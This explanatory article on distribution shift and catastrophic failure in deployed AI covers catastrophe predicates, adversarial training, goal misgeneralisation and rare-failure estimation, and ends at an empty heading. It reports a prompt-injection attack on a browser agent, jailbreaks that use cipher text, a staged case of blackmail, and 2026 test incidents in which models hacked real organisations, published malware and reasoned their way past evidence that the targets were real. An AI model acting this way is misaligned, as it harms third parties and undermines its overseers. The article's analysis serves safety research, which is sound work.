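# Distribution shift and catastrophic failure in deployed AI models: adversarial training, active learning and online fine-tuning

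## Training distribution, deployment and catastrophic failure

Distribution shift is any difference between the cases developers train a machine-learning model on and the cases it handles in use. It matters for safety because a model can do well on everything its developers tested and still do serious harm in a situation they did not test. Usually the harm is small and someone corrects it later, but some errors are irreversible, such as sending a payment that the bank will not return or hitting a pedestrian with a car. AI safety researchers study how such errors happen and how far developers can prevent them by looking for risky cases, training the model on them, and continuing to train it after release.

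The training distribution is the range of inputs a model is trained on and how often each kind occurs. The deployment distribution is the range of inputs the model receives in use and how often each kind occurs.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Programmers train it with an algorithm that changes the weights to reduce its errors on examples, rather than writing rules for its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes the main stages of training. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text and other data and learns to predict what comes next. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement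 learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the algorithm makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalised ones less likely. The reward may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, for example of a sum or a piece of code.

All three stages change the weights only in response to cases that occur during training. Each demonstration corrects the model on one request, and each reward on one attempt. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on outputs that nobody wrote beforehand, but the tasks still come from a set that developers assembled. The model's response to any other request depends on whatever pattern it has learned. These models are useful because that response is often right, but no training step has checked it.

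Consider an invented refund agent, built on a language model, that handles refund requests for a large retailer. It receives one million requests a day. For each one it reads the customer's message, the attachments and the order record, and then it pays, refuses or passes the case to a member of staff. It has access to an account from which it could make a large unauthorised payment, and nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone out. Suppose too that the retailer has many business customers, so that large legitimate refunds are common and neither a low cap nor a manual review of every large payment is practical. (Where a cap or a review is practical, the operator should use it, and much of the problem goes away.)

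### Kinds of distribution shift

*Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any change in the joint probability distribution of inputs x and their correct answers y. This includes changes in the inputs, the answers or the link between them. In the table, p(y | x) is the probability of an answer given an input.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | Example for the refund agent |
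|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (changed inputs) | p(x), the inputs that arrive | p(y \| x), the correct answer to each input | Customers begin to send photographs of receipts where they used to type order numbers |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift (changed mix of cases) | p(y), how common each answer is | p(x \| y), what the cases behind each answer look like | Fraudulent claims rise from 1% to 10% of requests but look as they did before |
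| Concept shift (changed correct answer) | p(y \| x), the correct answer to a given input | Often p(x), the inputs | The retailer cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 |

Concept shift is the hardest of these for any learning system, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), because the change happens outside the learning procedure. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an extreme case in which the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nothing in the pictures reveals the change, so no method can guarantee that a classifier will still work after the shift without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

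With such an assumption, developers can sometimes repair the damage cheaply. For covariate shift the textbook's method gives each training case the weight

β(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x),

so that inputs common in use count for more in training. If photographed receipts made up 1% of the refund agent's training cases and make up 20% of live requests, each photographed case counts twenty times. Developers need a sample of live inputs to estimate the ratio, but nobody has to label that sample. The method fails where p_train(x) is zero. The ratio is then infinite, and in any event the training set holds no such case to which anyone could attach a weight. Somebody has to go and get one.

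Testing on more data from the same source will not expose the gap. The same chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from that engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture. Deployment can also cause the shift. If a lender's model favours applicants who wear Oxford shoes, applicants will soon start wearing them without becoming more creditworthy. Fraudsters would study the refund agent in the same way and submit more of the kinds of requests it pays.

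### Average-case and worst-case performance

Ordinary training minimises an average. For a model f and n training cases the quantity is

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i),

where the loss ℓ measures how bad the model's answer to input x_i is, given the correct answer y_i. Average-case performance is the expected score over a whole distribution of inputs. Worst-case performance is the score on the input where the model does worst. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, trace rare, very bad outputs to this averaging: a failure on a tiny subset of inputs barely moves the sum.

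The two measures can rank versions of the refund agent in opposite order, as these invented figures show. Version A mishandles 2% of requests in small ways and never makes the large payment. Version B mishandles only 0.1%, but makes the large payment once in ten million requests. On a test of 10,000 requests, B's error rate would be about a twentieth of A's, and there is a 99.9% chance that B would make no large payment. At a million requests a day in deployment, B has about a 10% chance of making the payment on the first day and about a 95% chance within thirty days. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same gap between testing and deployment for chat models, which may give safe answers throughout a small beta test but still reveal dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests.

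Version B can fail without distribution shift if it handles enough requests, but shift can make the failure far more frequent. Suppose one odd phrase in a message triggers the payment, and the phrase occurs in one training case in ten million. If fraudsters discover the phrase and put it into one live request in a thousand, the agent receives it a thousand times a day.

### The catastrophe predicate

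In this research, a catastrophe is an output or action so harmful that even one occurrence is unacceptable. The idea goes back at least to *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, which gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Christiano scored a learner separately on the probability of a catastrophe and the reward it earns if none occurs.

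Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, gave the setting a more precise form, which they tried out on a story-writing system with injuries to characters standing in for catastrophes. It has three parts. The first is a system π that takes an input x and produces an output y, possibly a different one each time. The second is a catastrophe predicate c(x, y), a yes-or-no function that is true when output y is a catastrophe in response to input x. The third is a score for ordinary quality,

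R(π) = E[r(x, π(x))],

the average over ordinary inputs of a rating r for each output. The aim is a modified system with a much lower rate of catastrophes, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, whose R is about as good as before.

Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can evaluate c safely on any example during training, but that it is too slow or expensive to evaluate on every live case. Otherwise the operator could easily solve the problem by running c on each proposed action and blocking the bad ones. For the refund agent, c(x, y) is true when y is a large payment that no policy or authorised person approved. An investigator might need twenty minutes to check this by reading the contract and making phone calls. Checking a million requests a day would take about 330,000 hours of work daily, but checking a few thousand training cases is feasible.

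The separate score R guards against an agent that avoids unauthorised payments by refusing every refund. In the AXRP interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler made this point about his team's safety filter, which could have achieved perfect safety by rejecting everything. One could instead include c in the rating r as a huge penalty, but his team kept them separate so that ordinary training could improve r while the methods for rare failures worked on the simpler yes-or-no question.

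Much then depends on how people define c, which has to take into account both what the agent did and what happened afterwards. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that if c depends only on outcomes, some environments will produce the forbidden outcome whatever the agent does. If the bank's own software sends a payment twice, no training of the refund agent could have prevented it. Christiano warned that a capable system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human judge, in which case the labels are wrong and training on them does not help. Ziegler, who had worked with a definition that turned out too broad, advised defining the true catastrophe narrowly and training the agent to avoid a wider set of cases around it. The refund agent's trainers might penalise every payment with doubtful approval, large or small, so that a slight misjudgement near the edge of that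 wider set does no lasting damage.

### High stakes and low stakes

A high-stakes setting is one in which a single decision can cause a catastrophe. In a low-stakes setting, a small number of decisions never matters much, so only average behaviour over time counts. How many decisions count as "small" depends on the latency, which is the number of decisions a model makes before developers can retrain it on recent inputs. If the retailer can collect the day's cases, label a sample and retrain overnight, the refund agent's latency is about a million decisions.

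Most of those decisions are low-stakes. If the agent starts refusing valid claims because customers have switched to photographed receipts, some people wait a day or two for their thirty dollars. The next version does better, and the loss in the meantime is small compared with the value of the whole service. The large payment is high-stakes, and deploying an improved version the next morning does not recover the money. The same agent therefore works in both settings, and a method that suits low-stakes decisions may not help with high-stakes ones.

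Even in a low-stakes use, a slight bias against one group of customers adds up to serious harm if it is repeated every day and nobody can recognise it in the individual decisions. In the AXRP interview, Ziegler separates this difficulty of judging outputs well from the difficulty of high stakes, a distinction he credits to Christiano. Even if every training case were judged perfectly, the difficulty of high stakes would remain, because the system must also get live cases right when nobody is checking its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, concluded that current techniques reduce failure rates but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. It considered agents a heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before the harm is done.

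### The remedial loop

The main remedy is a cycle of seven steps, and the methods with names of their own each supply one or two of them.

1. Find or select cases. In automated adversarial search, a program or another model looks for inputs on which the model fails. In active learning, the learner or a selection rule chooses which cases a human or other trusted source should label, for example those on which several versions of the model disagree.
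2. Label them. People, or another trusted source, evaluate c and give the correct action. Where a learner may ask such a source what to do, the source is its mentor.
3. Retrain. Adversarial training is training on inputs that someone searched for because the model fails on them. (Many writers use the term for the search and the training together.)
4. Test. A held-out evaluation uses cases, and kinds of case, that developers kept out of training. Developers also check here that R has not dropped.
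5. Deploy the new version.
6. Watch it in use, through logs, complaints and automatic monitors.
7. Repeat. Online fine-tuning continues the training on data from the model's own deployment, and failures seen in use give the next search somewhere to start.

In theory, the first four steps could be enough. Christiano described a version with unlimited checking, which runs the agent in every possible environment, adds any catastrophe to the training data with a penalty, and repeats. With a competent learner, this ends after a limited number of corrections. But the number of possible environments grows exponentially, so any practical search covers only some of them.

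Companies already run the loop on products that can do damage. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concerns a browser agent that reads email, clicks on pages and could be tricked into sending money. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read. OpenAI trained a model to invent such attacks. In one, a planted email led the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on successful attacks, released it to all users, and planned to add real-world attacks to the process. The company did not guarantee that the agent would be secure, and it expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

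In 2026 OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks generated by a dedicated attacker model, GPT-Red, and reported that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. Because GPT-Red also generated the training attacks, this result is weaker evidence of robustness than a test against an attacker not used in training would be.

If the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, that error can enter the loop at step six, when the customer complains. But developers have to find the large payment at step one, before release, because the money is already gone by the time the payment appears in the logs.

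## Why a model that behaves well in training can fail in new situations

If the refund agent's developers have to find the large payment before release, they need to know how well a good record in training predicts performance on live requests. Learning theory partly answers this by limiting how far the failure rate can rise when familiar kinds of request become more common, but the limit doesn't hold when new kinds arrive.

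### What good performance in training guarantees

Suppose that no input is more than w times as frequent in deployment as in training, so that p_deploy(x) ≤ w · p_train(x) for every x. Suppose also that the model and the correct answers stay the same. The failure rate is a sum over inputs of how often each one arrives, multiplied by how often the model fails on it. The shift multiplies each term by at most w, so

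failure rate in deployment ≤ w × failure rate in training.

Suppose the refund agent makes the unauthorised payment once in a million requests drawn from its training distribution, and some kinds of request become up to 10,000 times as common after release. The failure rate after release is then at most 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%. At a million requests a day, one bad payment a day could become 10,000. The rate reaches 1% only if the requests that trigger the payment are the ones that became 10,000 times as common. A rush of returns after Christmas probably wouldn't increase those requests that much, but fraudsters who had found the trigger phrase would.

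If training held no cases of some kind, no finite w exists for it. Let q be the share of live requests that belong to such kinds. The most one can then prove is

failure rate in deployment ≤ w × failure rate in training + q,

because the model might fail on every one of the new requests. If q is 1%, a flawless training record is compatible with 10,000 failures a day. The agent may well handle all the new requests correctly, as language models often do, but that depends on how it generalises, and the frequencies contain no information about that.

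A better-known result does cover inputs that training lacked. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved it for classifiers that give one of two answers, such as "pay" or "refuse". Let H be the set of rules that the training method could produce. For any rule h in H,

ε_deploy(h) ≤ ε_train(h) + ½ d + λ.

The first term, ε_train(h), is the rule's error rate on the training distribution, which developers can estimate with an ordinary test.

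The second term depends on how much rules in H can disagree. Take two of them and find the share of training inputs on which their answers differ, then the share of live inputs on which they differ. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those shares that any pair produces. For instance, one rule might pay when the order record supports the claim, and another when the message contains a valid order number. If they differ on 1% of training requests but on 20% of live ones, because customers have started sending photographs, then d is at least 0.38. The bound therefore allows the error rate to rise by 19 percentage points. Estimating d takes unlabelled live inputs but no correct answers. (With a finite sample the theorem adds a further term, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.)

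The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any single rule in H could achieve. It is large under concept shift, as when the retailer cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30. Suppose 5% of claims come between day 31 and day 60, both before and after the change. A rule that ignores the change must get each of those claims wrong either before or after it. If H contains only such rules, λ is at least 5%.

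Measuring λ requires correct answers for live cases, which the developers lack. A worse problem for catastrophes is that the bound adds to the failure rate instead of multiplying it, so even a tiny divergence makes the bound useless. With d = 0.002 and λ = 0, an agent that never failed in training could still fail once in a thousand requests, or a thousand times a day if it handles a million requests daily.

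### When several rules fit the training data

A large d means that H contains two rules that mostly agree in training but often disagree in deployment. If both rules score equally well on the training data, the training score cannot show which one the model has learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left of the level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in a random place, the agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they often ran straight past the coin.

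The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would also have failed, but only through incompetence. The difference matters for the refund agent because skilfully completing the wrong payment causes the catastrophe, whereas crashing on an unfamiliar request pays nobody.

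Langosco and colleagues also varied the training levels. When they placed the coin randomly in as few as 2% of them, the trained agents missed it far less often. This lowered w in the frequency bound from infinity to about 50, because levels of a kind that made up 2% of training made up all of the test. The bound alone guarantees little here, since an agent that missed every displaced coin would still have succeeded in about 98% of training levels. The change helped because the two rules now earned different rewards, so training could correct an agent that had learned the wrong one.

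The same failure occurred in another of their games, where agents collected keys to open chests and only the chests earned a reward. Training levels had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with more keys than chests, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

These were small networks, and the experimenters had created the ambiguity themselves. The results show that the failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in a large language model. They also make the repair look easier than it usually is. Langosco and colleagues knew which second rule to break, but the refund agent's developers would have to guess. Their agent might have learned to pay when an authorised manager approved the refund, or when a message contained the word "approved" in the usual place, or to follow some pattern nobody has noticed.

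### Competence can carry over further than good conduct

In CoinRun, the agent could still play the game well after the change, but it no longer pursued the coin. *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) looks for a similar split in language models by examining whether a model that learns to work with an unfamiliar form of text will refuse harmful requests in that form as reliably as in plain English.

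Their main unfamiliar form was a letter-substitution code, in which each letter always stands for the same other letter. It keeps the meaning, and anyone with the key can reverse it. The researchers tested eight models, four with openly available weights and four commercial. They fine-tuned some models on coded text and gave others worked examples in the prompt. They then decoded the coded answers and compared them with the answers to the same questions in plain text. They measured ability with three standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, and safety with a set of harmful requests. Each test had 100 questions.

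For the fine-tuned models, the results on school mathematics problems and harmful requests were these:

| Model | Maths correct, plain | Maths correct, coded | Harmful responses, plain | Harmful responses, coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 63.3% | 64.3% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 54.7% | 55.3% | 18.7% | 69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.0% | 4.7% | 3.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7% | 54.0% | 80.3% | 78.0% |
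| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.0% | 88.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |

Llama, Gemma and GPT-4.1 mini fit the pattern well. Qwen lost almost all its mathematical ability but kept most of its score on the science test. Mistral already answered most harmful requests in plain English, so its safety could not get much worse. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on everything written in code, including harmful requests, so it was safe there only because it could not use the code.

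Some of the harm in the table was trained in directly, because Li and colleagues made a tenth of the fine-tuning data harmful coded examples. But they also report that the gap can appear when all the coded training examples are harmless, although harmful ones often widen it. The two commercial models that learned the code from the prompt alone provide cleaner evidence, because nobody changed their weights. Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the ability tests moved by at most 7.3 percentage points, while its rate of harmful responses rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from zero to 12.0%, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

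A likely reason is that a model acquires its general abilities from the enormous variety of text in pretraining, while developers add most of its safety behaviour afterwards with a much narrower set of examples. The experiment does not isolate that cause, and few customers write in code. Li and colleagues limit their conclusions mainly to the controlled setting. Still, the result suggests that if the retailer introduces a new claim form and the refund agent processes it fluently, this is poor evidence that the agent will be equally careful about approvals.

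### New opportunities in a familiar setting

A model can fail in deployment even when its inputs look like those it saw in training. Suppose the refund agent trained with a payment tool that rejected anything over $500, and the live tool has no such limit. Customers write the same messages about the same products, so a statistical comparison of live and training messages finds no difference. But the agent can now make payments over $500. It didn't need to check the size of a payment in training because the tool did, so it may never have learned to.

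Some researchers call this a high-level distribution shift. The basic workings of the domain stay the same, so the model remains competent, but its wider situation changes. It might have new permissions, less supervision or access to information it can misuse. In a staged test, for example, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail after finding compromising information about an engineer.

Critics of the term "distribution shift" object that everything shifts all the time, so the term does not help anyone decide which changes to worry about. They also point out that a model may discover new options as it becomes more capable, even if its surroundings stay the same. Both objections seem right. A narrower, more practical question is what the model can do now that it could not do in training, and whether any training case penalised it for doing so.

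### Anthropic's cyber-evaluation incidents

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests. It published its main investigation that September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a piece of secret information, the flag. Developers use these exercises to measure how dangerous a model could be in the hands of an attacker. In all four cases Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had built the test environments and a configuration error left them connected to the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run lasted about 10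 to 34 hours.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model found a way onto the real internet early on | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a company's database | The session timed out |
| An internal research model | The target machine shut down after 24 hours | Decided that the internet was a sealed replica and broke into an unrelated organisation's system | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
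| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model could not find the flag on the intended target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model had made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system and read one person's private information | The model used up its allowance of text |

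These incidents happened in tests, not in customers' use of a product. Anthropic had switched off the cyber safeguards that accompany its released models, as is usual in such tests. It later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of those released models, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely (all except the one involving Opus 4.6).

Models often work in simulations and sometimes face impossible tasks. But Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that had signs of both simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope, so its pre-release checks did not reveal the risk.

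In July Anthropic said that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. By September it considered this explanation too generous and identified two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is already doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

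The evidence for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence, but it rarely did so during the task. For the internal research model, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31% while it was deliberating about whether the system was real.

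Researchers then used resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in the record, often after editing what came before, to see whether it acts differently. They added signs that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it searched for a simulated way to do so in 22% of restarts.

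The timing of reminders also mattered. When a reminder to stay within the exercise came immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped at once in 90% of restarts. It did so in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects that the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun it.

The other two models responded to different changes. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission. Adding a domain registration record that showed the business was years old made no difference, because the model's written reasoning already treated the company as real. It still acted against the site in about two-thirds of restarts. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own in the incident, did so in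 only 5.5% of restarts from the same point, so its good behaviour may have been luck. When researchers gave it an explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it took that option every time within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic acknowledges that resampling has a weakness, because the restarted model inherits a long record of bad behaviour and may simply continue it. Researchers therefore also built fresh simulations of an exercise whose only solution lay outside its stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Five other Claude models ranged from 12% to 39%. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour. The results are also confounded because, in every run with severe harm, the model had written that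 the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was correct.

A later honeypot evaluation, which gives a model an opportunity to misbehave, produced much lower rates. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that Anthropic gave six models routine maintenance tasks in deliberately faulty test environments. Mythos 5 misused credentials or files it found outside the environment in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the four newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%. But the newest models also raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models, and the researchers do not know whether training or suspicion explains the improvement.

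Most of the evidence on the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people interpret them. The company engaged METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate them for an initial eight weeks. METR's report on Anthropic of 5 November 2026 covers the company's use of AI in its own research, not the incidents (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

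There is outside evidence for a separate incident with Mythos 5. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the model with internet access deliberately switched on and, again, without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

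Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated that test in simulation. They too found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They saw similar problems in other companies' models, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

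### How far distribution shift explains the incidents

Distribution shift explains part of this, through a mechanism like the one in CoinRun. Many of the environments in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by writing that the website or application was not real. It was right in those episodes, where assuming a simulation was as reliable as expecting the coin at the right-hand end in CoinRun's training levels. Anthropic thinks that such training may have biased its models towards assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain, an assumption that was false during the incidents.

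The contrast between skill and conduct also fits. The models remained highly competent on the real internet for hours, while their restraint gave way.

But a mistaken belief carried over from training cannot be the whole explanation. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real and attacked it anyway. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in AISI's simulations, researchers repeatedly edited the summary of events given to Mythos 5 to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, and its attack rate did not fall. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other Anthropic models did so in 0% to 13%. All four models faced the same unfamiliar situation,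 so the difference must come from the models and how Anthropic trained them.

Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier reports on its models. It also found mild biased reasoning in roughly 2% to 3% of Mythos 5's training episodes, most often when the model broke a rule because it expected the tests not to check for violations. The rate did not rise over training, which suggests that training did not consistently reward biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour.

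Anthropic did find one decision that probably made matters worse. While developing Mythos 5, it had trained one version with a few exercises that rewarded the model for respecting boundaries, for example by accepting that a blocked task was impossible, and another version without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic was used to seeing between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now regards removing the exercises as a mistake, although its test results at the time gave it little reason to think so.

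## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to see in ordinary testing

Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the behaviour behind its 2026 incidents because none of the tests included the right kind of task. Even a test with the right kinds of case can miss a failure that is too rare to appear in the number of cases tested. When no failures appear in a test, developers can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. They can often learn more from the same number of cases by choosing them differently.

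### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the refund agent makes the unauthorised payment with probability p on each request, and its developers run n independent tests without seeing it happen. The chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

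p ≈ 3/n.

According to the statistical rule of three, n tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure in n tests more than 95% of the time.

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, or 300 unauthorised payments a day at a million requests a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests don't show that. To bring the bound down to one payment a day, the developers would need 3 million clean tests, which would take a million hours to check at twenty minutes each.

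Measuring a rate takes even more tests than bounding it, since developers need to see about 100 failures before the standard error falls to 10% of the estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this takes about 100 billion runs of the model for an event with a probability of one in a billion.

The rule also has conditions that are easy to break. The tests must be independent, and 10,000 requests generated from 50 templates may carry little more information than 50 requests. All the tests must also be run on the version that developers release. If developers retrain the agent after finding a failure and then rerun the same cases, a clean result shows mainly that the agent has learned those cases.

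Above all, the tests must come from the deployment distribution. If they don't, the factor w from the frequency bound raises the limit to 3w/n. With 10,000 tests, no failures and w = 100, the limit is 3%, or 30,000 payments a day.

### Importance sampling

In ordinary testing nearly every case is harmless. Importance sampling lets developers test dangerous cases more often without distorting the estimate. They draw n cases from a riskier distribution q(x) and give each failure the weight p_deploy(x)/q(x). (Here q is a whole distribution, not the share of new requests in the earlier bound.) The estimated failure rate is

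(1/n) Σ [p_deploy(x_i) / q(x_i)] c_i,

where c_i is 1 if the agent fails on case i and 0 otherwise. If a kind of request is 100 times as common in the tests as in live use, it produces 100 times as many failures, and each counts for a hundredth.

Suppose one live request in 10,000 cites a special contract term. The agent makes the unauthorised payment on 1% of those requests and never on any other, so the true failure rate is one in a million, or one payment a day. Ordinary testing with 10,000 requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures. The developers instead take half of their 10,000 tests from requests that cite a contract term.

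| Kind of request | Share of live requests | Share of tests | Weight | Expected failures in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a contract term | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 50 |
| Any other | 99.99% | 50% | about 2 | 0 |

The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, which is one in a million, the correct rate. Its standard error is about 14%. Ordinary testing would take about 50 million cases to be as precise.

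The estimate can be too low if the agent also fails on requests that the developers didn't think were dangerous. Suppose one in every 10,000 live requests also contains an odd phrase, and the agent makes the payment on 10% of those. The true total is then eleven payments a day, but if q leaves out requests with the phrase, the estimate stays at one a day however many tests the developers run.

If such requests appear among the 5,000 other tests at their natural frequency, there is still a 95% chance that none of them produces a failure, and the estimate is again about one a day. In the remaining 5% of cases there is usually just one failure, and its weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 200 a day. Over many repetitions the estimates would average eleven a day, but the developers will run the tests only once and get a figure far too low or far too high.

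### A failure predictor learned from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) derived the q that gives the most precise estimate and a way to approximate it when nobody knows which cases are dangerous. If f(x) is the probability that an agent fails when it starts from condition x, the best q(x) is proportional to p_deploy(x) · √f(x). So if one condition is 100 times as likely as another to end in failure, developers should increase its frequency in the tests, relative to deployment, by a factor ten times as large.

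A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples for learning f. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind therefore learned it from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed often and whose failures were already recorded during training. They trained a small network to predict failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure in the finished agent, they drew 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

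They tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks, and hitting a wall counted as a catastrophe. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing, and falling counted as a catastrophe.

| Aim | Task | Episodes with random testing | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median of five agents) | Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
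| | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time | Driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a failure by a median factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. Random testing took about three days on average to find a humanoid failure, compared with six minutes using the predictor, plus 70 minutes to train it. The humanoid agent was trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a random test of that length would have had less than a 95% chance of finding even one failure.

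The improvement was smaller for estimating a rate, at 14-fold and 34-fold, because an estimate needs tests that cover all the ways of failing, while a search can stop at one failure. A simpler method is to rerun the agent on the conditions where it failed in training. This found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle those cases but still failed on others.

The predictor also helped choose which version to release. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not distinguish between those versions. Testing with the predictor identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily over training, so taking the last version would have been a poor rule.

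The method assumes that weaker versions fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. That is plausible for a refund agent that gradually learns to check approvals, because the forged approvals that fooled early versions are good cases to test for remaining errors. It is much less plausible if the agent developed the failure in its last week of training. The experiments were also easy in one respect, since a driving track took only twelve numbers to describe, while customers' messages vary in far more ways.

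### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

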